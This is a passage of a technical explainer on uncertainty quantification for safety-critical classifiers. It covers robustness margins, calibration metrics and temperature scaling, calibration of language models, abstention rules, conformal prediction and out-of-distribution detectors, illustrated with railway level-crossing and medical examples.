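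The quadratic approximation is least reliable for rare classes, where the measure is most useful. Toure and Stephens check the approximation by comparing its next term with C_k. By their threshold, C_k was reliable on more than 94% of pictures for the safe grades, but on only 63% for the most serious grade. A team that uses the measure should report this share for each dangerous class.

### How much error a prediction could withstand

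All these methods try to estimate uncertainty, which is hardest to do in new conditions. Robustness quantification instead calculates how wrong the model could be before its answer would change, much like the safety margin of a beam. This kind of robustness differs from the one discussed earlier, which concerns changes to the input rather than to the model.

The method needs a generative classifier, one that models how often each combination of features and class occurs. Let P(c, f) be the model's probability of class c together with features f. Now suppose that only a share 1 − ε of the true distribution follows the model, and the rest could be anything. In the worst case, all of that remaining share ε falls on the same features with the second most likely class. The prediction survives as long as (1 − ε)Δ is greater than ε, where Δ is the difference in P(c, f) between the two most likely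 classes. The largest share it can withstand is therefore

r = Δ / (1 + Δ)

Suppose the model chooses between two possible diagnoses and gives two patients the same one, each with a confidence score of 0.9. The first patient's features occur in 1% of people, so Δ = 0.009 − 0.001 = 0.008 and r is about 0.8%. The second patient's features occur in one person in 100,000, so r is about 0.0008%. Although the confidence scores are the same, the second diagnosis could change with an error in the model a thousand times smaller than the first would require.

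This is the global version. A local version keeps the model's structure and changes individual parameters, such as the probability of a fever given influenza. The local version has no simple formula, so a computer has to search for the point at which the answer changes.

*Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) compared both versions with uncertainty measures on 14 small public datasets and found none clearly better. A larger comparison, *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026), used 14 datasets of 148 to 3,000 records, on subjects such as credit, heart disease and exam results. The classifiers were naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, and generative forests, which are related to decision trees. For each measure, they removed predictions one at a time, starting with the least reliable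 by that measure, and averaged the accuracy of those that remained.

With naive Bayes, local robustness scored highest on 6 of the 14 datasets. Six uncertainty measures split the other 8, and none of them won more than 3. However, in a direct comparison, the aleatoric estimate beat local robustness on 8 of the 14 datasets. With generative forests, local robustness scored highest on 7.

Robustness did better when the training data were scarce and noisy. Detavernier and De Bock cut the training set to 50 records and corrupted each feature value in it with 20% probability, which created a shift between training and test data. The local version of robustness then scored highest on 9 datasets and beat the aleatoric estimate on 10. This supports their argument that a measure of tolerance is more useful when the actual uncertainty is hard to estimate, although random corruption is a simpler shift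 than the one caused by moving a classifier to another hospital.

They also combined the two approaches by taking a weighted average of each prediction's positions in the two rankings, with the weight tuned on the training data. With naive Bayes, combining the global version with the aleatoric estimate beat either alone on 8 datasets. With generative forests, combining the local version with total uncertainty beat either alone on only 2 datasets, and on the other 12 the tuning put all the weight on one of the two rankings. There is therefore a stronger case for calculating both than for combining them.

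Neither study used neural networks or images. Their datasets had only discrete features, and the global formula requires a model of how common each combination of features is, which an ordinary image classifier doesn't provide. Detavernier and De Bock suggest extending the local version to image classification, where shifts are common.

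## Testing whether stated confidence can be trusted

Most uncertainty measures only need to rank risky predictions above safe ones. A railway that lets trains proceed whenever the classifier gives "clear" a confidence score of 0.97 also needs to know how often such answers are wrong. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence scores match the frequency of correct answers, so that about 97% of its answers with a score of 0.97 are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

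P(answer is correct | confidence score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

The probability is over inputs drawn from one fixed distribution, which for a safety assessment should be the operational profile.

### The calibration test

1. Run the frozen classifier on fresh labelled inputs, and record each confidence score and whether the answer was right.
2. Put answers with similar scores into groups.
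3. In each group, compare the average score with the share of correct answers.
4. Plot accuracy against confidence. In this reliability diagram, a calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident one's lie below it, and an underconfident one's lie above it.
5. Average the gaps, weighting each group by its number of answers. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

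where n_m is the number of answers in group m and n the total. Suppose a test of 1,000 pictures gives these results:

| Confidence score | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 85% | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 400 | 70% | 0 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Even with an ECE this low, answers with a score of 0.95 are wrong 15% of the time, three times as often as the score implies. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap in any group, which is 0.10 here. An assessor should also ask whether each gap reflects overconfidence or underconfidence, which the ECE doesn't distinguish, and how many answers are in each group, which a reliability diagram doesn't show.

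### What the expected calibration error leaves out

The ECE depends on how the team groups the answers. Suppose 500 answers have a score of 0.82 and 92% of them are right, while another 500 have a score of 0.98 and 88% are right. If one group covers all scores from 0.8 to 1, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.90, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the group at 0.9 raises the ECE to 0.10, because the underconfidence in the first 500 answers no longer cancels out the dangerous overconfidence in the other 500.

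Very small groups cause the opposite problem by inflating the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 1,000 answers, all with scores close to 0.9, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.024 with ten groups of 100 and about 0.07 with 100 groups of ten. A team can estimate this effect by simulating a classifier whose chance of being right on each answer equals its score, then comparing the simulated ECE with the measured one.

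Published calibration figures are hard to compare because papers group answers differently. Guo and colleagues used 15 groups of equal width, whereas *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) used 100 groups with equal numbers of answers. The top group of 15 equal-width groups covers all scores from 0.933 to 1, so it mixes answers whose scores imply one error in 20 with answers whose scores imply one in 10,000. Gaps between score and accuracy also look harmless near the top. If answers with a score of 0.999 are right 99.5% of the time, the gap is only 0.004, but errors are five times as frequent as the score implies.

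Rare classes hardly affect the ECE. Suppose 100 of 100,000 pictures show an obstruction, and the classifier gives its answer a score of 0.95 on each of those 100 but is right on only half. Those pictures can add at most 0.00045 to the ECE, so the team should also test the score for the dangerous class on its own. Among pictures that get a score of 0.05 for "obstructed", about 5% should show an obstruction, whichever class the classifier chose.

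A useless classifier can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that predicting the base rate for every input is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. If one picture in 1,000 shows an obstruction, a classifier that always answers "clear" with a score of 0.999 is perfectly calibrated.

### Brier score and log loss

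A proper scoring rule avoids this weakness, because on average a forecaster gets the best score only by stating the true probability. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event has probability p and the classifier states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

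The second term doesn't depend on q, so the score is lowest at q = p. Log loss, which most classifiers minimise during training, is also proper. It is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the classifier gave to the outcome that occurred.

Ovadia and colleagues describe how the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of the groups differs from the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event occurs. In the test of 1,000 pictures, the event is a correct answer, which occurs 79% of the time:

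- Reliability = 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.006
- Resolution = 0.6 × (0.85 − 0.79)² + 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.79)² = 0.0054
- Uncertainty = 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.1659

The Brier score is therefore 0.1665. Log loss splits the same way, with Kullback–Leibler divergences in place of squared gaps. The table compares the original scores with two alternatives. Its last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half.

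| Scores | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUC, correct against wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.95 and 0.70) | 0.06 | 0.1665 | 0.540 | 0.61 |
| Always 0.79 | 0 | 0.1659 | 0.514 | 0.50 |
| Corrected (0.85 and 0.70) | 0 | 0.1605 | 0.498 | 0.61 |

The original confidence scores do slightly worse on both proper scoring rules than stating 0.79 every time, because their overconfidence worsens the result by more than their information improves it. The corrected scores do better than both the original scores and the constant 0.79. The AUC stays the same because the correction doesn't change the ranking.

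The two proper scores, the Brier score and log loss, treat confident mistakes differently. If a picture shows an obstruction, lowering the stated probability of an obstruction from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 raises the Brier penalty only from 0.980 to 0.9998, but doubles the log loss from 4.6 to 9.2. Ovadia and colleagues note that the Brier score is insensitive for rare events and that log loss can overemphasise extreme probabilities. For rare dangers, log loss is usually more informative, although a few wrong labels can dominate it.

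### Temperature scaling

The standard correction for overconfidence divides all the raw scores by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_k = e^(z_k/T) / Σ e^(z_j/T)

Temperature scaling keeps the network fixed and divides its raw class scores by a positive number T, the temperature. This doesn't change the order of the scores, so the chosen class and the error rate stay the same. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence scores, and one below 1 raises them. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled data not used in training.

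A single temperature can't correct every kind of miscalibration. If the classifier in the example has two classes, the best temperature is about 1.6, which changes 0.95 to 0.86 and 0.70 to 0.63. The ECE falls from 0.06 to 0.036, but the answers originally scored 0.70, which were calibrated, are now underconfident by 7 percentage points. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from old scores to new ones, so it could correct 0.95 to 0.85 and leave 0.70 unchanged, but it needs more data to do this reliably.

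Temperature scaling can also change what the system does. Suppose the railway stops trains whenever "obstructed" scores at least 0.10, even if "clear" scores higher. At a temperature of 1.6, a score of 0.05 rises to 0.14, so the train stops. The temperature is therefore part of the frozen classifier, and a team that changes it after the test has to recalculate the miss and false alarm rates.

The correction also depends on the quality of the labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that standard methods assume one correct label per input. Suppose 60% of people would call a type of picture "obstructed", but the team records only the majority answer. A classifier that gives "obstructed" a score of 0.6 then appears to be right every time, so temperature scaling would push its score towards 1. The paper instead fits the correction to the spread of the annotators'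 answers. This preserves the ambiguity, but 60% agreement among annotators doesn't show that 60% of such pictures contain an obstruction.

### From overconfident to underconfident networks

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were much less well calibrated than older, smaller ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%, while a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%. Temperature scaling reduced these to 2.0% and 1.3%. It also reduced the ECE of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. A correction with about 10,000 adjustable parameters raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.5%, because the team had only 5,000 images to fit them.

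Their explanation is that a network can keep lowering its training loss after it classifies nearly every training example correctly, by becoming more confident. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on test data got worse, which means the network's probabilities became less reliable even as its accuracy improved.

This no longer holds for every image classifier. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models and found that some of the most accurate, including Vision Transformers, were also among the best calibrated, even after temperature scaling. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the difference. For one design, the ECE after temperature scaling stayed at 0.0185 when the pretraining data increased from 1.3 million to 300 million images.

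Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three later designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images but had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. The ImageNet results didn't carry over to four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, were consistently better calibrated than transformers of either generation. An assessor therefore can't infer the size or direction of a model's calibration error from the age of its design.

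### Calibration under changed conditions

A temperature fitted to one set of conditions may be wrong for another. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by distorting the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table shows the median and upper quartile of the ECE across each dataset's 80 distorted versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
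|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Ensembles did best under strong distortion, and five members gave most of the benefit. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion, so extra size alone doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage.

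The advantage didn't extend to every kind of data. Ovadia and colleagues tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, simulating shift by replacing some of the input categories at random. The median ECE was 0.097 for the uncorrected network, 0.100 for the ensemble and 0.113 after temperature scaling, so temperature scaling made calibration worse. In a test that mixed DNA sequences from familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a score of at least 0.9 were right, even with the best method.

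More recent work supports the warning about temperature scaling but complicates the rest. Hekler and colleagues found that the ECE of their underconfident models fell as distortion increased, because accuracy dropped faster than confidence and cancelled part of the original underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence, so it no longer offsets the faster drop in accuracy. At the two strongest levels of distortion, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034.

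Calibration results on blurred photographs may also not carry over to images from a new hospital scanner. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with shifts that occur in practice, such as changes of scanner, location or tissue stain. Ensembles of three were better calibrated than single models, and networks that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. For single networks, adding a few unrelated images (photographs of textures) to the data for fitting the temperature improved calibration under shift. For ensembles, this often made calibration worse, and the best approach was to calibrate each member before averaging.

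Improving calibration under shift often made it worse in familiar conditions. A team therefore has to decide which conditions matter more, and should report calibration in both.

Label shift can spoil calibration too. In the crossing test, one picture in 20 shows an obstruction. If that share falls to one in 1,000 in use, the team has to multiply the odds of an obstruction in a given picture by (0.001/0.999) / (0.05/0.95), or about 0.019. A score of 0.5 that was calibrated on the test set then corresponds to a probability of only about 2%. The team can make this correction if it knows the new base rate.

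### Language models as classifiers

A company can use a language model as a classifier by asking it to label a message "safe" or "dangerous". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes three possible sources of a confidence score: the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, a figure it states in the text (such as "80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. One source can be well calibrated while another is not, so a supplier has to state which one the system uses.

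A team can calculate a confidence score from word probabilities in more than one way. If the model gives "dangerous" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.15, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.60 using the raw probability, or 0.80 if the team counts only the two permitted labels. Stated confidence can be used even when a model's word probabilities are unavailable, and it is sometimes better calibrated than they are for models tuned to follow instructions, but it is sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

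Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that language models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before they are trained to follow instructions. In further training on human preferences, people compare answers, and developers adjust the model to produce answers that people would prefer. This training makes models less well calibrated, even when accuracy improves, as OpenAI documented in its technical report on GPT-4.

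A simplified calculation shows one way that training for reward can make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose the training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the original model is calibrated and gives two possible labels probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and each label's reward is its chance of being right. With β = 0.2, the odds in favour of the first label rise from 0.7/0.3 to (0.7/0.3) × e², or about 17 to 1. The model now gives that label a probability of about 0.95, but it is still right only 70% of the time.

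In this example, a temperature of 3 would bring the score back to about 0.72. Real preference training also rewards tone and style, so the distortion may be less regular. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) also reports that this later stage of training severely degrades calibration. Blending the tuned model's weights with those of the original partly restores calibration in that paper while keeping accuracy high.

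There is little current evidence on how well recent models are calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports on nine of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They call the review an illustration and present no measurements of their own. A buyer can't use an older finding about GPT-4 to estimate how miscalibrated a newer model is, and good results on exam questions wouldn't show that the model is calibrated on the buyer's messages. The buyer has to run the test on labelled messages from its own operational profile, with the same prompt the system will use.

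### From a group of answers to a single input

A calibrated classifier's score gives the expected error rate for a group of answers, but doesn't show which answers are wrong. If the classifier gives 1,000 answers a day with a score of 0.99, a safety engineer can expect about ten of them to be wrong. A safety argument should use an upper bound on the group's measured error rate instead of the score. In the example, 90 of the 600 answers with a score of 0.95 were wrong, so the 95% upper confidence bound on their error rate is about 18%.

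The frequency can also differ within the group. Suppose the 400 answers with a score of 0.70 came from equal numbers of day and night pictures:

| Condition | Answers with a score of 0.70 | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 200 | 90% |
| Night | 200 | 50% |
| **Both** | **400** | **70%** |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated at this score overall, but at night its answers are no better than a coin flip. Calibration within subgroups requires the scores to match the accuracy in each one:

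P(answer is correct | score = p, subgroup = g) = p, for every p and every g

A team that finds this problem can correct the scores for each condition separately, so that a raw score of 0.70 becomes 0.90 by day and 0.50 at night. The system then has to detect which condition applies, which is easy for darkness and harder for a dirty lens. The team also needs far more data. Four conditions and ten score ranges make 40 combinations, so collecting 200 answers for each would take 8,000 labelled pictures, or many more if some combinations are rare.

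With finer subgroups, the frequency comes from pictures more like the one being classified, but it can't be measured from that picture alone. Subgroups also protect only against differences that somebody thought to test, so the classifier could still give a picture of the fallen wind-turbine blade a score of 0.97 for "clear".

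## Deciding when the classifier should not answer

If a railway knows how often its classifier is wrong at a given confidence score, it can refuse to act on the least reliable answers. The classifier then abstains, and a person, a second sensor or an automatic stop takes over. The remaining answers are usually more accurate, but each abstention takes time or labour. The whole system becomes safer only if whatever takes over does better than the classifier would have.

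### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) treated abstention as a decision problem for machines that read printed characters, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. Suppose a mistake costs 100, handing over costs 5 and a correct answer costs nothing. If the classifier's answer has probability p of being wrong, then

- answering costs 100p on average
- handing over costs 5.

Suppose a mistake incurs a loss of 100 and handing the case over incurs a loss of 5. If the classifier's answer has probability p of being wrong, answering has an expected loss of 100p, so the classifier should abstain when 100p > 5, or p > 0.05. In general, if a mistake incurs a loss of L and handing over incurs a loss of r, it should abstain when p > r/L.

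With two classes, the more likely one is wrong at most half the time, so a system should never abstain if handing the case over is more than half as bad as a mistake. The system's probabilities also need to be accurate only near the threshold for abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the limit on the chance of error is 0.2, the system should answer whether the likelier class has a probability of 0.88 or 0.96.

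The rule also applies when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a missed obstruction has a loss of 1,000, a needless stop 10 and a handover 5, and let p now be the probability of an obstruction. Answering "clear" has an expected loss of 1,000p, which is below 5 only if p is under 0.005. Answering "obstructed" has an expected loss of 10(1 − p), which is below 5 only if p is over 0.5. When p is between 0.005 and 0.5, the system should hand the picture over.

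*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is suboptimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In the calibration example, answers with a score of 0.95 were wrong 15% of the time. Each one therefore has an expected loss of 15, three times that of a handover, although the score implies that the two are equal.

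Many teams can't quantify how bad a handover is compared with an error. They can set a maximum error rate for the answers and answer as often as possible, or set the share of inputs that must get an answer and minimise the errors. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. The system ranks inputs by their probability of error, or by expected loss if some errors are worse than others. It answers those below a threshold and, where necessary, chooses at random whether to answer those exactly at it.

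The thresholds can be very different, though. Suppose the inputs fall into three groups:

| Share of inputs | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 15% | 4% |
| 5% | 20% |

With costs of 100 and 5, Chow's rule answers the first two groups and hands over the third, which gives an error rate of about 0.7% among the answers. A team that only wanted to keep this rate below 1% could also let the classifier answer a random 28% of the third group, even though one in five of those answers would be wrong. A limit on the average error rate allows a low error rate on easy inputs to offset a high one on dangerous inputs, so a safety requirement should also limit the probability of error for any single answer.

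### The trade-off between errors and answers

Two figures describe a classifier that may abstain. The answer rate is the share of inputs on which it answers, which the literature on abstention calls coverage. The selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

selective risk = P(wrong and answered) / P(answered)

Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the risk and answer-rate curve. For the level-crossing test of 1,000 pictures, it might include these points:

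| Lowest score that gets an answer | Answers | Errors | Selective risk | Upper bound (95%) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 24 | 2.4% | 3.4% | 2,400 |
| 0.80 | 950 | 12 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1,450 |
| 0.95 | 850 | 4 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1,150 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 2,100 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3.0% | 4,500 |

The last column uses costs of 100 and 5 and assumes that whoever takes over makes no mistakes. Under these assumptions, a threshold of 0.95 has the lowest cost. In the last row, the observed error falls to zero, but the upper bound rises to 3.0% because it is based on only 100 answers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also warns that estimates of selective risk become unstable when the classifier answers few inputs.

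Most abstentions are unnecessary even at the cheapest threshold. Of the 150 pictures the classifier hands over, it would have got 130 right and 20 wrong. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, recommends reporting both the share of mistakes that abstention removes (here 20 of 24, or 83%) and the share of abstentions that prevented a mistake (20 of 150, or 13%). If a supplier quotes only the 83%, the railway cannot tell how much of its work will be on pictures the classifier would have got right.

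With a perfect ranking, the classifier could have answered all 976 pictures it got right and abstained on the other 24. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) attribute the gap between this ideal and real classifiers to five causes: Bayes error, approximation error, a poor ranking, too little data, and practical problems such as distribution shift. Using more data to set the threshold reduces only the part of the gap caused by too little data.

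They also show that correcting the confidence scores does little for selective risk if the correction keeps the scores in the same order. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes the order, so a new temperature changes the threshold the team sets but not which pictures a threshold can separate. A better measure of uncertainty can change the order. For the retina photographs, Toure and Stephens report that their per-class measure reduced the rate of missed serious cases, averaged over all answer rates, by 34.7% compared with mutual information.

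### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

The upper bounds in the table no longer hold if the team picks the best of the five thresholds after seeing the results. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, solved this with a search that tries only a few thresholds and corrects for each one:

1. Sort m labelled examples that played no part in training by their confidence score.
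2. Set the threshold at the middle of the list, and count the answers and errors above it.
3. Calculate the Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate, with the permitted chance of failure divided by the number of steps, log₂ m rounded up.
4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to answer more inputs. If not, raise it.
5. Repeat for the planned number of steps, and report the final threshold with its bound.

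With 5,000 examples, the search takes 13 steps. Geifman and El-Yaniv allowed a total failure probability of 0.001 for each search, which leaves about 0.00008 for the bound at each step. The table shows some of their results, with answer rates measured on separate test images. In the "top five" results, an answer counts as right if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

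| Task and network | Guaranteed error rate | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 26% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, top five | 2% | 59% |

The error on the test images stayed below the bound in every reported case. These networks are old, and a more accurate network could answer more often at the same error rate. The results are still useful evidence that the method works, and that keeping the error rate low on a hard task may mean answering only a quarter of the inputs.

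Another option is to fix a short list of thresholds in advance and correct the bound for the number of thresholds, as with a list of candidate networks. With the five thresholds in the crossing's table, the bound at 0.95 rises from 1.1% to 1.4%. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) applies this correction to a system that answers mathematics problems and checks its answers with formal proofs. The guarantee covers the frozen pipeline from generating candidate answers to selecting one, so changing any step would require recalibration.

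These guarantees hold with high probability for the threshold the team installs. Other methods control only the expected error, averaged over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. Uddin and colleagues point out that an expected guarantee allows frequent violations in individual deployments, which makes it weaker evidence for a safety-critical system.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives an expected guarantee for the simplest possible method, which chooses the lowest threshold that meets the target on the calibration data. The guarantee adds a margin that depends on how far the threshold moves when one example is removed:

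margin = 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1)

Here α is the target error rate, n is the number of calibration examples, and K is the largest number of places in the sorted list by which the threshold can move. With a target of 2%, 999 examples and an average K of 3, the margin is about 0.6 percentage points. Angelopoulos adds this margin to the error rate among answers, but his proof bounds the excess per input, not per answer. Dividing the margin by the fraction of inputs answered corrects this. If the classifier answers 60% of inputs, the margin becomes about 1 point, and the error rate among answers is guaranteed to be at most about 3%.

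A classifier with a guaranteed error rate may still almost never answer. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) therefore proposes a single certificate that covers the error among answers, the answer rate and the usefulness of the system. According to the paper, earlier methods usually certified only the error among answers.

### Conformal prediction

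Conformal prediction gives the classifier an alternative to a single answer or none. It outputs a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, whatever the classifier's quality. With 999 labelled examples that the classifier has not learned from and an allowance of 10% for errors, it works as follows:

1. For each example, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
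2. Sort the 999 scores and take the 900th smallest, q. In general, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error allowance.
3. For a new picture, calculate the same score for every possible class.
4. Put every class with a score of at most q into the prediction set.

If q is 0.7, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.3. A picture with probabilities of 0.97 for "clear", 0.02 for "litter" and 0.01 for "person" gets the set {clear}. A picture with 0.55 for "clear", 0.10 for "litter" and 0.35 for "person" gets {clear, person}, and the railway can stop the train because the set contains "person".

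The proof assumes only that the 999 examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The score of the new picture's true class is then equally likely to take any position from 1st to 1,000th. The set contains the true class if that position is between 1st and 900th, which has probability 900/1,000. For any n, the probability is at least 1 − α and, if no two scores are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Here the bounds are 0.900 and 0.901.

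This probability is the coverage of the prediction sets, averaged over both new pictures and possible calibration sets. For one particular calibration set of 999 examples, the true coverage will usually lie between 88% and 92%, and it falls below 90% almost half the time. *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2023) uses a result about sorted samples that gives a firmer guarantee. By this result, if the team takes the 915th smallest score instead of the 900th, it can be 95% confident that coverage is at least 90%. One of the paper's simple sample-size formulas requires about 22,400 examples for the same confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

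### Why 90% on average may protect nobody in particular

Coverage can average 90% and still be much lower for a particular class. If people appear in 1% of pictures, the sets could omit "person" every time a person is on the track and still reach 90% by covering 90.9% of the other pictures. Coverage can also vary between conditions. If 80% of the pictures are taken by day, coverage of 95% by day and 70% at night averages 90%.

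A class-wise version calculates a separate q for each class from examples of that class alone. Each class then has its own guarantee, so at least 90% of the pictures that show a person will have "person" in the set. The guarantee also holds under label shift, because label shift changes how often people appear but not what pictures of them look like. However, this version needs more data. A 1% error allowance for "person" requires at least 99 pictures of people. With exactly 99, the threshold is the worst score among them, which may be so high that "person" appears in almost every set.

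The team can apply the same method to day and night separately but, as with calibration, not to a single input.

If a system answers only when its prediction set contains exactly one class and hands over otherwise, the error rate among its answers can be higher than the failure rate across all sets. Suppose 10% of all sets miss the true class, 60% of sets contain one class, and all the failures fall among those single-class sets. The error rate among the answers is then 0.10/0.60, or 17%. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) addresses this in two stages, first deciding which inputs to accept and then building prediction sets for those. The second stage has to be calibrated for accepted inputs, since they are not a random sample of all inputs.

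### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction treats every omitted class as equally bad. Conformal risk control replaces this yes-or-no failure with a loss between 0 and 1. It has a setting θ, and increasing θ must never increase the loss, as when a higher θ adds more classes to the set. Angelopoulos gives the rule as choosing the smallest θ for which

(total loss on the n calibration examples) / (n + 1) ≤ α − 1/(n + 1)

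The right-hand side allows for a loss of 1 on the new example, the largest possible loss. With n = 999 and α = 0.1, the total loss must be at most 99. If the loss is 1 whenever the set omits the true class, this permits up to 99 omissions and gives the 900th smallest score again.

Graded losses are more interesting for safety. Suppose missing a person counts as a loss of 1 and missing a piece of litter as 0.1, and the average loss must stay below 0.01. The total loss can then be at most 9, which the classifier could reach by missing 5 people and 40 pieces of litter, or 9 people and no litter. The team therefore still needs a separate limit on missed people.

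The rule can fail badly if increasing θ sometimes increases the loss. Abstention has this problem because raising the threshold can increase the error rate among answers if it removes more correct answers than wrong ones. Angelopoulos's stability margin is meant for such cases.

None of these methods keeps its guarantee under arbitrary distribution shift, because the new inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples. In the day and night example, raising the share of night pictures from 20% to 40% lowers coverage from 90% to 85%. If the team knows the new share, it can give night examples more weight when it calculates q, as with reweighted test results. Weighting doesn't help with a fallen wind-turbine blade if the classifier has no class for it, because no prediction set can then include the correct class.

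### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some systems therefore use a separate detector for out-of-distribution inputs. It gives each picture an unfamiliarity score, such as the distance between its features and those of the nearest training pictures, and hands over pictures that score above a threshold. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, distinguish three reasons for rejecting a prediction: the classifier has probably made an ordinary mistake, the input is of an unknown kind, or somebody has forged or altered the input. A detector may be good at catching one of these problems and poor at catching another. For example, the classifier may correctly label an unfamiliar snowy picture of an empty track but mislabel a familiar foggy picture.

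Researchers usually report two measures of a detector's performance:

- **AUC**: here, the probability that an unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a familiar one.
- **False positive rate at 95%**: the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector lets through when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. "Positive" here means "familiar", the reverse of its usual meaning for an alarm.

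Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose the crossing's camera supplies 10,000 pictures a day, one of which shows something unfamiliar. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar pictures and lets through 20% of unfamiliar ones will reject about 500 familiar pictures a day and catch the unfamiliar one on four days out of five. Someone reviewing the rejected pictures would therefore see about 625 familiar ones for every unfamiliar one.

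The results also depend heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers chose. Khokhar and colleagues note that most confidence measures have been tested only on data like the training data, so their behaviour on unknown inputs is unclear. They say there are suggestions for addressing this problem but no established best practice. Their own monitor, SPROUT, combines several uncertainty measures to decide whether to accept each prediction, without access to the classifier's internal workings. They tested it on 35 datasets with more than 20 classifiers, and report that it consistently rejected a significant share of the mistakes and, in some cases, all of them. Because the share varied so much, it is essential to test the monitor on the buyer's own data.

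### When detection can't be learned

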